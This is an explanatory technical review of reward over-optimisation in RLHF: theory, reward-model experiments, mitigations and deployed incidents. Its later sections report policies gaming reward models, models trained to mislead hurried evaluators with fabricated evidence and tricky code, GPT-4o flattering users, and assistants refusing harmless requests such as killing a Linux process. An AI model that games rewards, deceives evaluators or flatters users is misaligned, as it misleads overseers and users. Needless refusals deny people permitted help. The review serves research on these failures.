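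exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t × (gold reward − mean)) over those responses. Each term in the sum averages exp(t²σ²/2), so the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives Δ ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and choosing t to minimise it gives Δ ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

If p is 0.001 (an invented value) and M is 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 6.4, so the gain can't exceed 3.6 standard deviations, even if the policy is allowed more than 6.4 nats of KL divergence. Doubling the data would raise the 6.4 nats by less than 0.7. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that developers increase K in line with log(pM). But PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a PPO run stopped at 6.4 nats could miss most of the available improvement.

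A policy can eventually get within a factor of √2 of the limit as K and M grow, if the developer picks about √(2M) responses and has labellers compare every pair. This also holds with noisy Bradley–Terry labels, because each response's share of wins becomes a reliable guide to its quality.

The theory limits how high gold reward can peak but doesn't explain why it then falls. In the proof that this limit is nearly tight, the proxy reward is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the labels. Any policy's average proxy and gold rewards are then equal, so over-optimisation cannot occur. The theory also unrealistically assumes that rewards are independent, so a label carries no information about responses outside its comparison. A real reward model can learn from one correct proof what to look for in another.

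### Testing the limit with 600 to 300,000 comparisons

To test the predicted effect of data, Aouad and colleagues had their 70B gold model label 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts. They trained their Qwen3 reward models for one epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold reward that either best-of-n or the simulated KL-penalised policy reached on new prompts.

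They then fitted a + b × f(M) to these peaks, using four choices of f(M). The table gives R², the share of the variation each curve explains, for seven of the ten combinations they tested. In the noisy condition, 34% of the labels differed from the gold model's preference.

| Reward model | Labels | Optimisation | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
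| 0.6B | exact | simulated policy | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | noisy | simulated policy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | noisy | simulated policy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | exact | simulated policy | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √log M from log M. For the 0.6B model with noisy labels, log M fits slightly better, though none of the four comparisons for that model was statistically significant. With exact labels, the tests favoured √log M for the two larger models.

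The two curves are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. If they agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. Under either curve, each further gain requires multiplying the size of the dataset. If the peak gain were proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would multiply it by only about 1.4, since √(log 300,000 / log 600) ≈ 1.4. The fitted curves also include the constant a, so the measured ratio can differ.

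More data also meant more prompts and more updates. Each update used 600 comparisons from two prompts, so the reward model received one update with the smallest dataset and 500 with the largest. Part of the improvement may have come from the longer run or more varied prompts. The four-epoch test by Gao and colleagues suggests that extra updates alone would not have been enough to produce the improvement, but it used different models and much smaller datasets.

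Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies, so their results may not carry over to PPO, which can make new kinds of response common. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

### Why benchmark accuracy is a poor guide

Developers often compare reward models by accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

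Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, investigated why, using 14 open reward models and mathematics problems with answers that could be checked. For each reward model, they applied best-of-n with up to 1,024 samples and fitted curves to the proxy and gold rewards. Their measure of over-optimisation is

γ = area between the proxy and gold curves / area under the gold curve,

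with both areas running from d = 0 to the largest distance tested. If the gold curve is d(0.8 − 0.2d) and the proxy curve is 0.8d, then between d = 0 and d = 2 the areas are 0.53 and 1.07, so γ is 0.5. Gold reward never falls over that range, so γ measures how much the proxy overstates the improvement, whether or not over-optimisation in the narrow sense has begun.

Reward models with a lower γ generally led to better results on mathematics tests, with both PPO and best-of-n. But calculating γ requires scoring over 500,000 responses per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a benchmark that could predict γ with less computation, and compared 16 designs. The table shows how well some of them predicted γ for two policies, with the correctness of the final answer as the gold reward. An r² of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

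| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | r², MetaMATH-Mistral 7B | r², Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one solution in different styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
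| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from various models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three, from various models | Three, from various models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The top row shows the design of the mathematics questions in RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. The human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could score well by preferring short solutions, even if it couldn't recognise mathematical mistakes. This shortcut would help little during best-of-n, where all the candidates come from the same policy.

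In the last two rows, a reward model gets credit only if it scores every correct solution above every incorrect one. This is closer to best-of-n, where a single overrated incorrect solution can be selected. Suppose a reward model has a 5% chance of scoring each incorrect solution above the correct one, independently of the others. It picks the correct solution 95% of the time against one incorrect alternative, 63% of the time against nine, and only 4% of the time against 63.

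PPO learns from the scores of all its samples, not just the best ones. This may explain why the benchmark that best predicts γ need not be the best for choosing a reward model for PPO. One benchmark design had an r² of nearly 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO performance, while another exceeded 0.83 with PPO performance. Kim and colleagues interpret this as Goodhart's law applied to benchmarks, and advise against designing a benchmark solely to predict γ. But with 14 reward models, an r² of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.91, so the difference could be due to chance.

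Kim and colleagues also tested a benchmark with three acceptable and three unacceptable responses per prompt on coding and safety tasks, using nine reward models and best-of-n with 16 samples. It predicted coding performance better than existing benchmarks. For safety, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the policy had refused or complied appropriately. The benchmark's r² with safety performance was not statistically significant, although its ranking of the reward models had a correlation above 0.6 with their ranking by safety performance. RM-Bench, an existing benchmark, had a strong negative correlation with safety performance, so choosing the reward model with the highest RM-Bench score would have tended to give worse safety results.

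## Tests of KL penalties, ensembles and cautious reward models

Developers who can't remove a reward model's errors can still limit the damage those errors cause. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, while ensembles and cautious reward models lower the scores of responses whose quality is uncertain.

### What a KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2B policy against a 1.2B reward model with several values of the KL coefficient λ. With larger coefficients, the KL divergence levelled off sooner, and so did the gold reward, which depended only on the divergence. At a given divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in gold reward. The proxy reward may have been higher because the penalty discourages changes that add divergence without raising the score, such as a drift towards British spelling, so more of the divergence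 comes from changes that do raise it.

A penalty can act like early stopping. If the proxy reward equals the distance d, the penalised objective is d − λd², which is highest at d = 1/(2λ), so a long run settles there. The gold reward here follows the invented PPO curve from the learning-rate example, d(1 − 0.4 log d), which reaches a maximum of 1.79.

| KL coefficient λ | Distance where the run settles | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
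|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 25 | 1.78 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 0.025 | 20 | 400 | −3.97 |

A run without a penalty also reaches a gold reward of 1.78 at d = 5, but then d keeps increasing. The penalty holds the policy at one point on the curve without improving the curve itself, so the developer no longer has to stop the run at the right moment. The developer does have to choose λ well, because a poor choice loses as much gold reward as a badly timed stop.

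This explains why a penalty could prove essential in later experiments. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained 1B Pythia policies with PPO to summarise Reddit posts. A separate language model, Qwen2.5 32B, compared the summaries with human-written ones. The starting model won 25.6% of the comparisons. After training with a KL penalty of λ = 0.05, the policy won 40.2% and had moved 9.2 nats from the starting model. Without a penalty, it won only 7.2% and had moved 192.6 nats. In Çağatan and Akgün's experiments, too, runs with a KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate where runs with an entropy bonus over-optimised.

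These results compare policies at the end of training, whereas Gao and colleagues compared them at equal KL divergence. The unpenalised policy must have passed 9.2 nats on its way to 192.6 and may have written good summaries at that point, but Xu and colleagues report only its final results.

Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on other settings. If a high learning rate adds random changes to the policy that make its text worse, a penalty could reverse some of them, because they increase KL divergence without increasing reward. A penalised run would then produce better text than an unpenalised one at the same KL divergence. Nobody has tested this by varying both the learning rate and λ and measuring the outcome with a gold reward.

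A KL penalty can also fail. Two of the 1B runs by Huang and colleagues drifted to 50 and 85 nats with λ = 0.05, although the same coefficient worked for Xu and colleagues on the same task and at the same initial learning rate. If the reward model makes a large enough error, the gain in score outweighs the penalty. Heavy-tailed errors would allow this even very close to the reference policy.

### Combining several reward models

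An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same preferences, usually with different random seeds. Their scores tend to be similar on text that resembles the training data but may differ widely on unfamiliar text, which is a sign that none of the scores is reliable.

There are three common ways to turn the ensemble members' scores into one reward: take the average, take the lowest, or take the average and subtract a multiple of the variance. In this invented example with five members, the last column subtracts half the variance.

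| Response | True quality | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − ½ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Odd fragment | 0 | 6, −1, 0, 1, 0 | 1.2 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| Padded answer | 0 | 3.0, 3.2, 2.8, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

A policy trained against the first member alone would learn to write the fragment. Averaging reduces that member's error but still scores the fragment slightly above the sound answer, while both cautious rules score it well below. None of the three rules helps with the padded answer, because every member overrates it by about the same amount.

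Caution can also teach the policy to avoid good but unusual answers, because the ensemble members may disagree about them. If the ensemble uses the lowest score, developers first have to put the members' scores on a common scale, because each reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Otherwise, a member whose scores all happened to be 100 points below the others' would always supply the minimum.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules in a synthetic design like that of Gao and colleagues, with and without random errors in 25% of the labels. For best-of-n, the two cautious rules almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved performance by up to 70% over a single reward model. For PPO, they always reduced over-optimisation but did not always prevent it. Adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance,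 so an ensemble may let a developer use a weaker penalty.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more guarded conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* They found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar text could score an optimised policy's outputs very differently. Ensembles gave better results than single models, especially when their members started from separately pretrained language models rather than sharing one pretrained model and differing only in fine-tuning. But some forms of reward hacking persisted in every ensemble because all the members made similar errors. On a helpfulness task, for instance, policies learned to format too many answers as lists.

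A short calculation shows how shared errors limit an ensemble. Split each member's error into a part that all members share and a part of its own. If the total variance is s² and the shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of it, the average over k members has an error variance of

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If the members' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging five members cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single member's. If half the variance is shared (ρ = 0.5), five members cut it only to 60%, and adding more can't bring it below 50%. The cautious rules do no better against shared error, because a shared error of 2 points raises both the average and the lowest score by 2 points and leaves the variance between members unchanged.

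The synthetic design probably favoured ensembles, because a gold model supplied the labels and any bias in them counted as correct by definition. If human labellers all liked lists, every ensemble member would learn that preference.

A later comparison doesn't settle which rule is best. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* compared its own method with ensembles using each of the three rules. On helpfulness prompts, the lowest-score rule was the hardest to beat with Llama 2 7B, while the plain average was the hardest with Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

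An ensemble can help without being much better than a single model at ranking pairs like those in its training data. In four comparisons with 2B Gemma models, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* found that an ensemble was only 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate than a single model on held-out pairs.

### A reward model trained to doubt its favourites

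Xu and colleagues' own method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), needs only one reward model. It starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats a simple procedure. For each prompt, the starting policy writes 64 responses, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Training then lowers the score of that response relative to a response from the reference policy, while keeping the model's predictions consistent with the preference data. The loss is

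score of the chosen response − score of the reference response + 10 × preference loss.

Suppose a reward model's total loss is ten times its preference loss plus the gap between its scores for its chosen response and the reference response. Two models fit the labels equally well, with a preference loss of 0.60, but the gap is 6 points for the first and 1 point for the second. Their total losses are 12 and 7, so training favours the second. A third model removes the gap, but only by contradicting some labels, which raises its preference loss to 0.75 and gives it a total loss of 7.5. The second model still has the lowest total loss, so training can preserve high scores that the labels support.

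With the PET reward and no KL penalty, PPO produced a policy that won 40.8% of comparisons with human summaries, even though its KL divergence from the starting policy was 114 nats. With the ordinary reward model and the same settings, the win rate was 7.2%. This is good evidence that a large KL divergence does not by itself mean bad text.

The evidence that PET beats a KL penalty is weaker. Over two random seeds, PET averaged 41.4% and ordinary PPO with λ = 0.05 averaged 40.5%. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred PET's summaries to the penalised policy's 57.2% of the time, a clearer lead, but to DPO's only 51.2% of the time. Xu and colleagues list one PPO configuration, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and one epoch, and report no search over λ, so a better coefficient might have closed the gap.

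They also trained policies to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. The model that supplied the preference labels also scored the results, so the gold reward was exact. PET reached 98.3% in one run, compared with 91.8% for penalised PPO and 95.0% for DPO. PET's average over two seeds was 96.1%, which implies that the second run scored about 93.9%, below DPO.

The theory behind PET covers best-of-n sampling but not PPO. Xu and colleagues prove that if the reward model can represent the true reward, best-of-n with PET's pessimistic reward does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the preference data covers well. Best-of-n with 64 samples moves only 3.2 nats from the starting policy, while a PPO policy at 114 nats can write text that the starting policy would almost never produce. PET's training could not have directly lowered the scores of such text, so its success with PPO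 may depend on the task or on the small models in the experiment.

### Restricting what the reward model can use

Other methods change how the reward model represents a response. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes InfoRM, which forces the model to summarise each prompt and response as a short list of random numbers and to compute the score from that list alone. For each number, the model chooses a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and then draws a sample. Training adds a cost for every number that departs from a standard normal distribution:

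½ × (μ² + s² − 1 − log s²).

With μ = 0 and s = 1, the penalty is zero, but the number is pure noise and tells us nothing about the response. With μ = 2 and s = 0.5, it carries some information, and the penalty is 2.3 nats. The model keeps a detail only if it improves preference predictions enough to outweigh the penalty it adds. This is called an information bottleneck.

The bottleneck should discard details that don't help to predict the labels, but it is less likely to discard misleading details that do. If labellers consistently chose longer answers, length would help to predict their choices, so the summary would keep it.

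InfoRM can also supply a penalty to replace KL divergence. This penalty measures how far a response's summary is from the summaries of the starting model's responses, relative to their normal spread in each direction. A shift of 1 counts as 10 units in a direction where the spread is 0.1, but as half a unit where the spread is 2. Rewording a sentence can add many nats of KL divergence while barely changing the summary, so this penalty should leave the policy freer to change its style.

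GPT-4 compared PPO policies trained using InfoRM to PPO policies trained using a standard reward model. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Language model | Helpfulness: standard | Helpfulness: standard with KL penalty | Harmlessness: standard | Harmlessness: standard with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.5–13.9 | 64.4–9.9 | 63.6–7.6 | 34.9–28.4 |
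| Llama 3 8B | 40.5–20.1 | 63.1–12.1 | 69.2–6.5 | 25.1–27.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.5–8.6 | 70.5–9.1 | 68.6–9.5 | 37.6–32.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.1–13.4 | 62.1–14.7 | 69.7–5.9 | 29.7–37.8 |

InfoRM easily beat the unpenalised standard reward model in every comparison. On harmlessness, however, adding a KL penalty to the standard model removed most of InfoRM's lead, and with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 InfoRM lost more often than it won. With its own penalty added, InfoRM won 33.9% of the Qwen2.5 comparisons and lost 27.1%.

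The table also gives indirect evidence about the KL penalty. The penalty made the standard model much harder to beat on harmlessness but not reliably on helpfulness, and with Llama 3 it apparently made the policy less helpful. Win rates against a common opponent are an imperfect way to compare two policies, but this pattern is consistent with a penalty coefficient, λ, that was too large for helpfulness. The table includes only one KL-penalised standard policy per language model, so we can't tell from it whether a smaller λ would have balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better.

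The Bayesian non-negative reward model, or BNRM, restricts the final step of the scoring. An ordinary reward model multiplies thousands of internal features by positive or negative weights and adds the results. BNRM computes

reward = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … ,

where θ measures how strongly a response activates each factor and Φ is that factor's weight for all responses. Neither can be negative, and training pushes many of them towards zero. A long answer might activate a length factor at 5, but if the weight of that factor is zero, its length earns nothing. The model treats both θ and Φ as uncertain quantities and learns a distribution for each.

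On test pairs whose worse response was longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.49 for a standard reward model and 0.12 for BNRM. But the standard model picked the better response in only 33.6% of these pairs and BNRM did so in 36.3%, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

For the PPO test, the researchers trained two 8B Llama models and measured accuracy on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the starting models. But the published averages for the starting models don't match their eight listed scores, and averaging those scores gives gains of about 7.5 and 0.2 points. More than half of the 7.5-point gain comes from one trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts,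 so a change in how it formatted its answers seems a more likely cause.

With the corrected averages, BNRM still leads all five other methods by at least 6 points on the first model, but four of the five now score higher than BNRM on the second.

GPT-4.1 compared responses from the first BNRM policy and its starting model, preferring the BNRM policy in 50% of comparisons and the starting model in 22%. Two human experts judged 50 pairs each. One preferred the BNRM policy's response in 26 pairs and the starting model's in 21, a difference that could easily be chance. The other preferred the BNRM policy's in 25 and the starting model's in 10. These comparisons suggest that PPO improved the policy, but they don't show that BNRM was responsible, because the starting model had not gone through PPO with an ordinary reward model.

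### How baseline tuning can create an apparent gain

A new method can look better than the standard one because the standard one was run with a poor learning rate, λ or stopping point. Suppose a method only halves the distance the policy moves at each update. On the invented PPO curve, a baseline run that ends at twice the best distance has a gold reward of 1.10. With the new method and the same number of updates, the policy ends at the peak, where the gold reward is 1.79. Halving the baseline's learning rate would have given the same 63% improvement.

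Comparing the two methods at identical settings can also mislead. When Xu and colleagues trained against the PET reward with λ = 0.05, the coefficient they used for the ordinary reward model, the win rate was 36.0%, compared with 40.2% for the ordinary model. Someone who tested PET only at that setting would conclude that it made the policy worse. The best λ depends on how widely a reward model's scores vary and how reliably its errors stay small, and these methods deliberately change both.

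In Xu and colleagues' best-of-n tests, PET's lead over the ordinary reward model shrank from 9.8 percentage points with 16 samples to 7.2 with 64 and 2.6 with 128. The ordinary model's win rate was highest at 128 samples, the largest number tested, so it might have improved further with more. They highlight the 64-sample result in their introduction, but the lead is 5 points when each method is compared at its own best number of samples.

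Trying more settings for a new method than for its baseline also biases the comparison, just as picking the best of many snapshots exaggerates a gain. If developers report the best of ten equally good settings for the new method but run the baseline only once, the new method's expected advantage on 256 prompts is nearly 5 percentage points. That is more than five times the difference between PET and penalised PPO in average win rate against human summaries.

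Tuning doesn't explain every result. BNRM varied the strength of its main new setting, and even the weakest choice scored 72.7% on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for the standard model. This is solid evidence that BNRM is more accurate on the benchmark, though accuracy is a poor guide to how a reward model will hold up under optimisation. PET's unpenalised policy also beat the ordinary one by 40.8% to 7.2%, a gap too large to be due to chance. Stopping training earlier might have helped the ordinary policy, but PET did not need to stop earlier to get its result.

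A method can be useful without raising the best attainable quality. If the gold reward stays high over a wide range of KL divergences, a developer with no reliable judge can misjudge λ or training length by more before the text gets worse. To measure this, researchers would have to publish the whole curve of gold reward against KL divergence for each method instead of one final score.

A fair comparison would give every method the same number of trial runs to choose its learning rate, λ and stopping point, then repeat the chosen settings with several new seeds. It would include a standard model with a KL penalty and one without a penalty that stops early. It would also test each part of a new method separately. Ackermann and colleagues did this when they moved only the KL penalty's reference point, which produced most of their method's gain.

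## Evidence from human judges and deployed assistants

Most experiments on over-optimisation used language models to judge the outputs, but in a few studies people read the optimised text. Their judgements confirm that text can get worse while the reward model's score rises. These studies also show that people can be wrong about which answers are good, a problem that experiments with a synthetic gold reward can't detect because they define that reward as correct.

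### Summaries that readers stopped preferring

*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's 2020 study of Reddit summaries, provides the most direct human test. The study used PPO to train several policies against one reward model, with a different KL coefficient for each policy. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with ones written by the posts' authors. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the reward model kept predicting gains while labellers liked the summaries less, and its scores eventually became negatively correlated with human preferences.

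The study includes samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats. One man's own summary of his post gave his age and city and said he wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and continues with complaints about his fitness. All eight samples contain "negatively effecting", a triple question mark and "pls", whatever the post was about, but each still gives the rough gist. If the summaries kept to the task's limit of 48 tokens, the policy gave each token it wrote, on average, at least 180 times the probability that the starting model gave it.

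This policy had exploited an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. With a later reward model, labellers preferred a 6.7B policy's summaries to the original posters' own about 65% of the time, even after the researchers controlled for length. Human judges therefore confirmed both the early gains from RLHF and the later fall. The comparison varied only the KL coefficient, so it gives no direct evidence about learning rate or training length.

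The study also tested how well various scores predicted which of two summaries a labeller would prefer. One of these was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

| Predictor of a labeller's choice | Summaries by the 6.7B model before RLHF | Summaries by the 6.7B model after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3B reward model | 67.5% | 57.4% |
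| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Log-probability under the 6.7B starting model | 54.3% | 47.3% |

Every predictor did worse on the trained policy's summaries. This may be partly because the comparisons were harder, since labellers also seemed to agree less with one another (though their 60.4% agreement rate has a standard error of about 6 points). Log-probability, the quantity behind perplexity, did no better than chance after RLHF, so a perplexity check would not have helped to choose between these summaries.

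### Crowdworkers and preference models at Anthropic

The split-data experiment that Lambert describes comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). They ran it with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the training and held-out scores eventually diverged at every size. Larger preference models were more robust to over-optimisation.

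Bai and colleagues call these experiments "not conclusive" because the training and held-out models may make the same mistakes. The KL penalty did little to restrain the policies, since with λ = 0.001 it deducted only 0.1 points from the reward at a KL divergence of 100 nats.

Crowdworkers provided a more independent check by comparing responses from different snapshots of a training run. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1-point gain in preference model score should lead people to prefer the new responses 73% of the time, equivalent to 174 Elo points. The crowdworkers' ratings rose substantially during training, though not by the amount the preference model scores implied, so this failure is milder than the one in the summarisation study.

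Preference models also became less accurate as responses got better. A preference model trained on all the data picked the crowdworkers' choice in 74% of pairs from the early models, but in 67% of pairs from policies trained with RLHF.

Earlier in the project, many policies had given the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users who expressed the slightest displeasure to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues trace this to how they collected the harmlessness data. Crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and then chose the more harmful of two responses, so the data showed what to avoid but little about how to answer a difficult request well. A flat refusal was easy to learn and probably enough for a very good score.

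The policy's harmlessness scores reached the upper tail of those in the preference data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. Bai and colleagues concluded that the policy was over-optimised for harmlessness and probably under-optimised for helpfulness. Stopping earlier would have reduced the needless refusals, but the policy would have missed later gains in helpfulness. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

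Publicly released assistants also refused harmless requests. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert shows Meta's Llama 2 declining to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a program. He argues against blaming the training method itself, because developers' data guidelines set the balance between caution and usefulness, and the system prompt also affected such answers.

### When people approve wrong answers

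Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared human approval with correctness on two tasks. In one, a 7B model answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which choice was right. In the other, a 7B model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to read and test each one. The researchers had the correct answers to the questions and a full set of tests for each program, so they could check both the models' work and the evaluators' judgments.

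They used PPO with three rewards. For reading, one reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers, and another was trained on people's judgements of arguments for this kind of question. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, to imitate evaluators who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

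| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

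Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. With the second reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

Approval can rise without a gain in accuracy if evaluators approve more of the wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and evaluators approve all of those. If the share of wrong answers they approve rises from 40% to 65%, total approval rises from 70% to 82.5% while accuracy stays at 50%.

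The trained reading model defended wrong choices with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. In one case it fabricated statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators therefore relied more on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of them.

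The error in the training reward has two parts:

correctness − training reward = (correctness − human approval) + (human approval − training reward).

In the summarisation study, people disliked text that the reward model scored highly, so a more accurate reward model would have helped. In Wen and colleagues' study, human approval rose with the training reward but correctness did not, so even a reward model that predicted the evaluators perfectly would still have rewarded persuasive wrong answers. More labels from equally hurried evaluators would not fix this, and neither would an ensemble trained on their labels.

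However, the experiment did not train directly on the approval it measured. The judgements behind the second reading reward came from people with no time limit, and the programming reward came from tests rather than a learned model. The results therefore suggest that evaluators share some weaknesses with these rewards, but they don't show how strong the effect would be if the same evaluators supplied the training labels.

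When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness as a control, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. This makes the reward a more likely cause than PPO itself. Lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' mistakes, because on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds, compared with 540). The programming result is less certain than the others because it comes from only ten evaluators (p = 0.049).

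The study compares models only before and after training, so it does not show whether correctness rose and then fell during a run or stayed flat throughout. The results therefore do not establish over-optimisation in the strict sense, but they weaken the case for using human preference as the final check on a policy, because these evaluators would have favoured the trained models in a blind comparison. On tasks where persuasive mistakes are likely, raters need more time or some questions with known answers.

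### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

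OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller of the company's two accounts. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI calls this explanation an "early assessment".

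Before the release, scores on fixed sets of test questions were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user data than to the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

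OpenAI says in its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback. This suggests a fault in the human signal, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A thumbs-up records only that a user liked an answer, and a user may sincerely like an answer that serves them badly.

A small example separates the effect of changing the rewards from the effect of optimising them harder. Suppose a candid reply scores 1 on the primary reward and 0 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0 and 1. The total reward gives feedback a weight of w and the primary reward a weight of 1 − w. If the two replies start out equally likely, the optimal policy flatters this often:

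| Weight on user feedback, w | KL coefficient λ = 0.2 | KL coefficient λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 27% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 88% |

The weight determines whether training increases or decreases flattery, and a smaller λ makes the change larger in either direction. With a weight of 0.6, flattery increases from the first update, so stopping early would limit the damage but would not make the model more candid.

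OpenAI's account directly supports a changed mix of rewards as the main cause, although the company published no test that isolates one change from the others. The evidence for over-optimisation in the strict sense is much weaker, because neither account gives the learning rate, the training length, the KL divergence or results from snapshots taken during training.

Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, nevertheless treats the update as a case of over-optimisation. He says the feedback signal "overpowered" the primary rewards, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's that the primary signal lost influence. He explains this with an intuition that reinforcement learning always improves whichever objective is easiest to move. The update does fit a looser definition of over-optimisation, since training on a flawed measure produced behaviour that looked good on that measure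 but was bad by OpenAI's own standards.

Public voting can reward style in a similar way. In the same month, Meta announced Llama 4 with a second-place ranking on Chatbot Arena. According to Lambert, the ranking belonged to an experimental version that was tuned for Arena voters and gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji, and the released version later ranked far lower. This suggests that voters rewarded the style, but it does not show which version was more useful.

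Lambert also reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, released a snapshot that did better on mathematics, coding and reasoning instead of the ones that scored highest on chat tests judged by language models. They chose it by measures less open to that kind of inflation.

### How a reward for playfulness produced goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a much less serious problem to one particular reward. ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit was strongest in "Nerdy", an optional personality that produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

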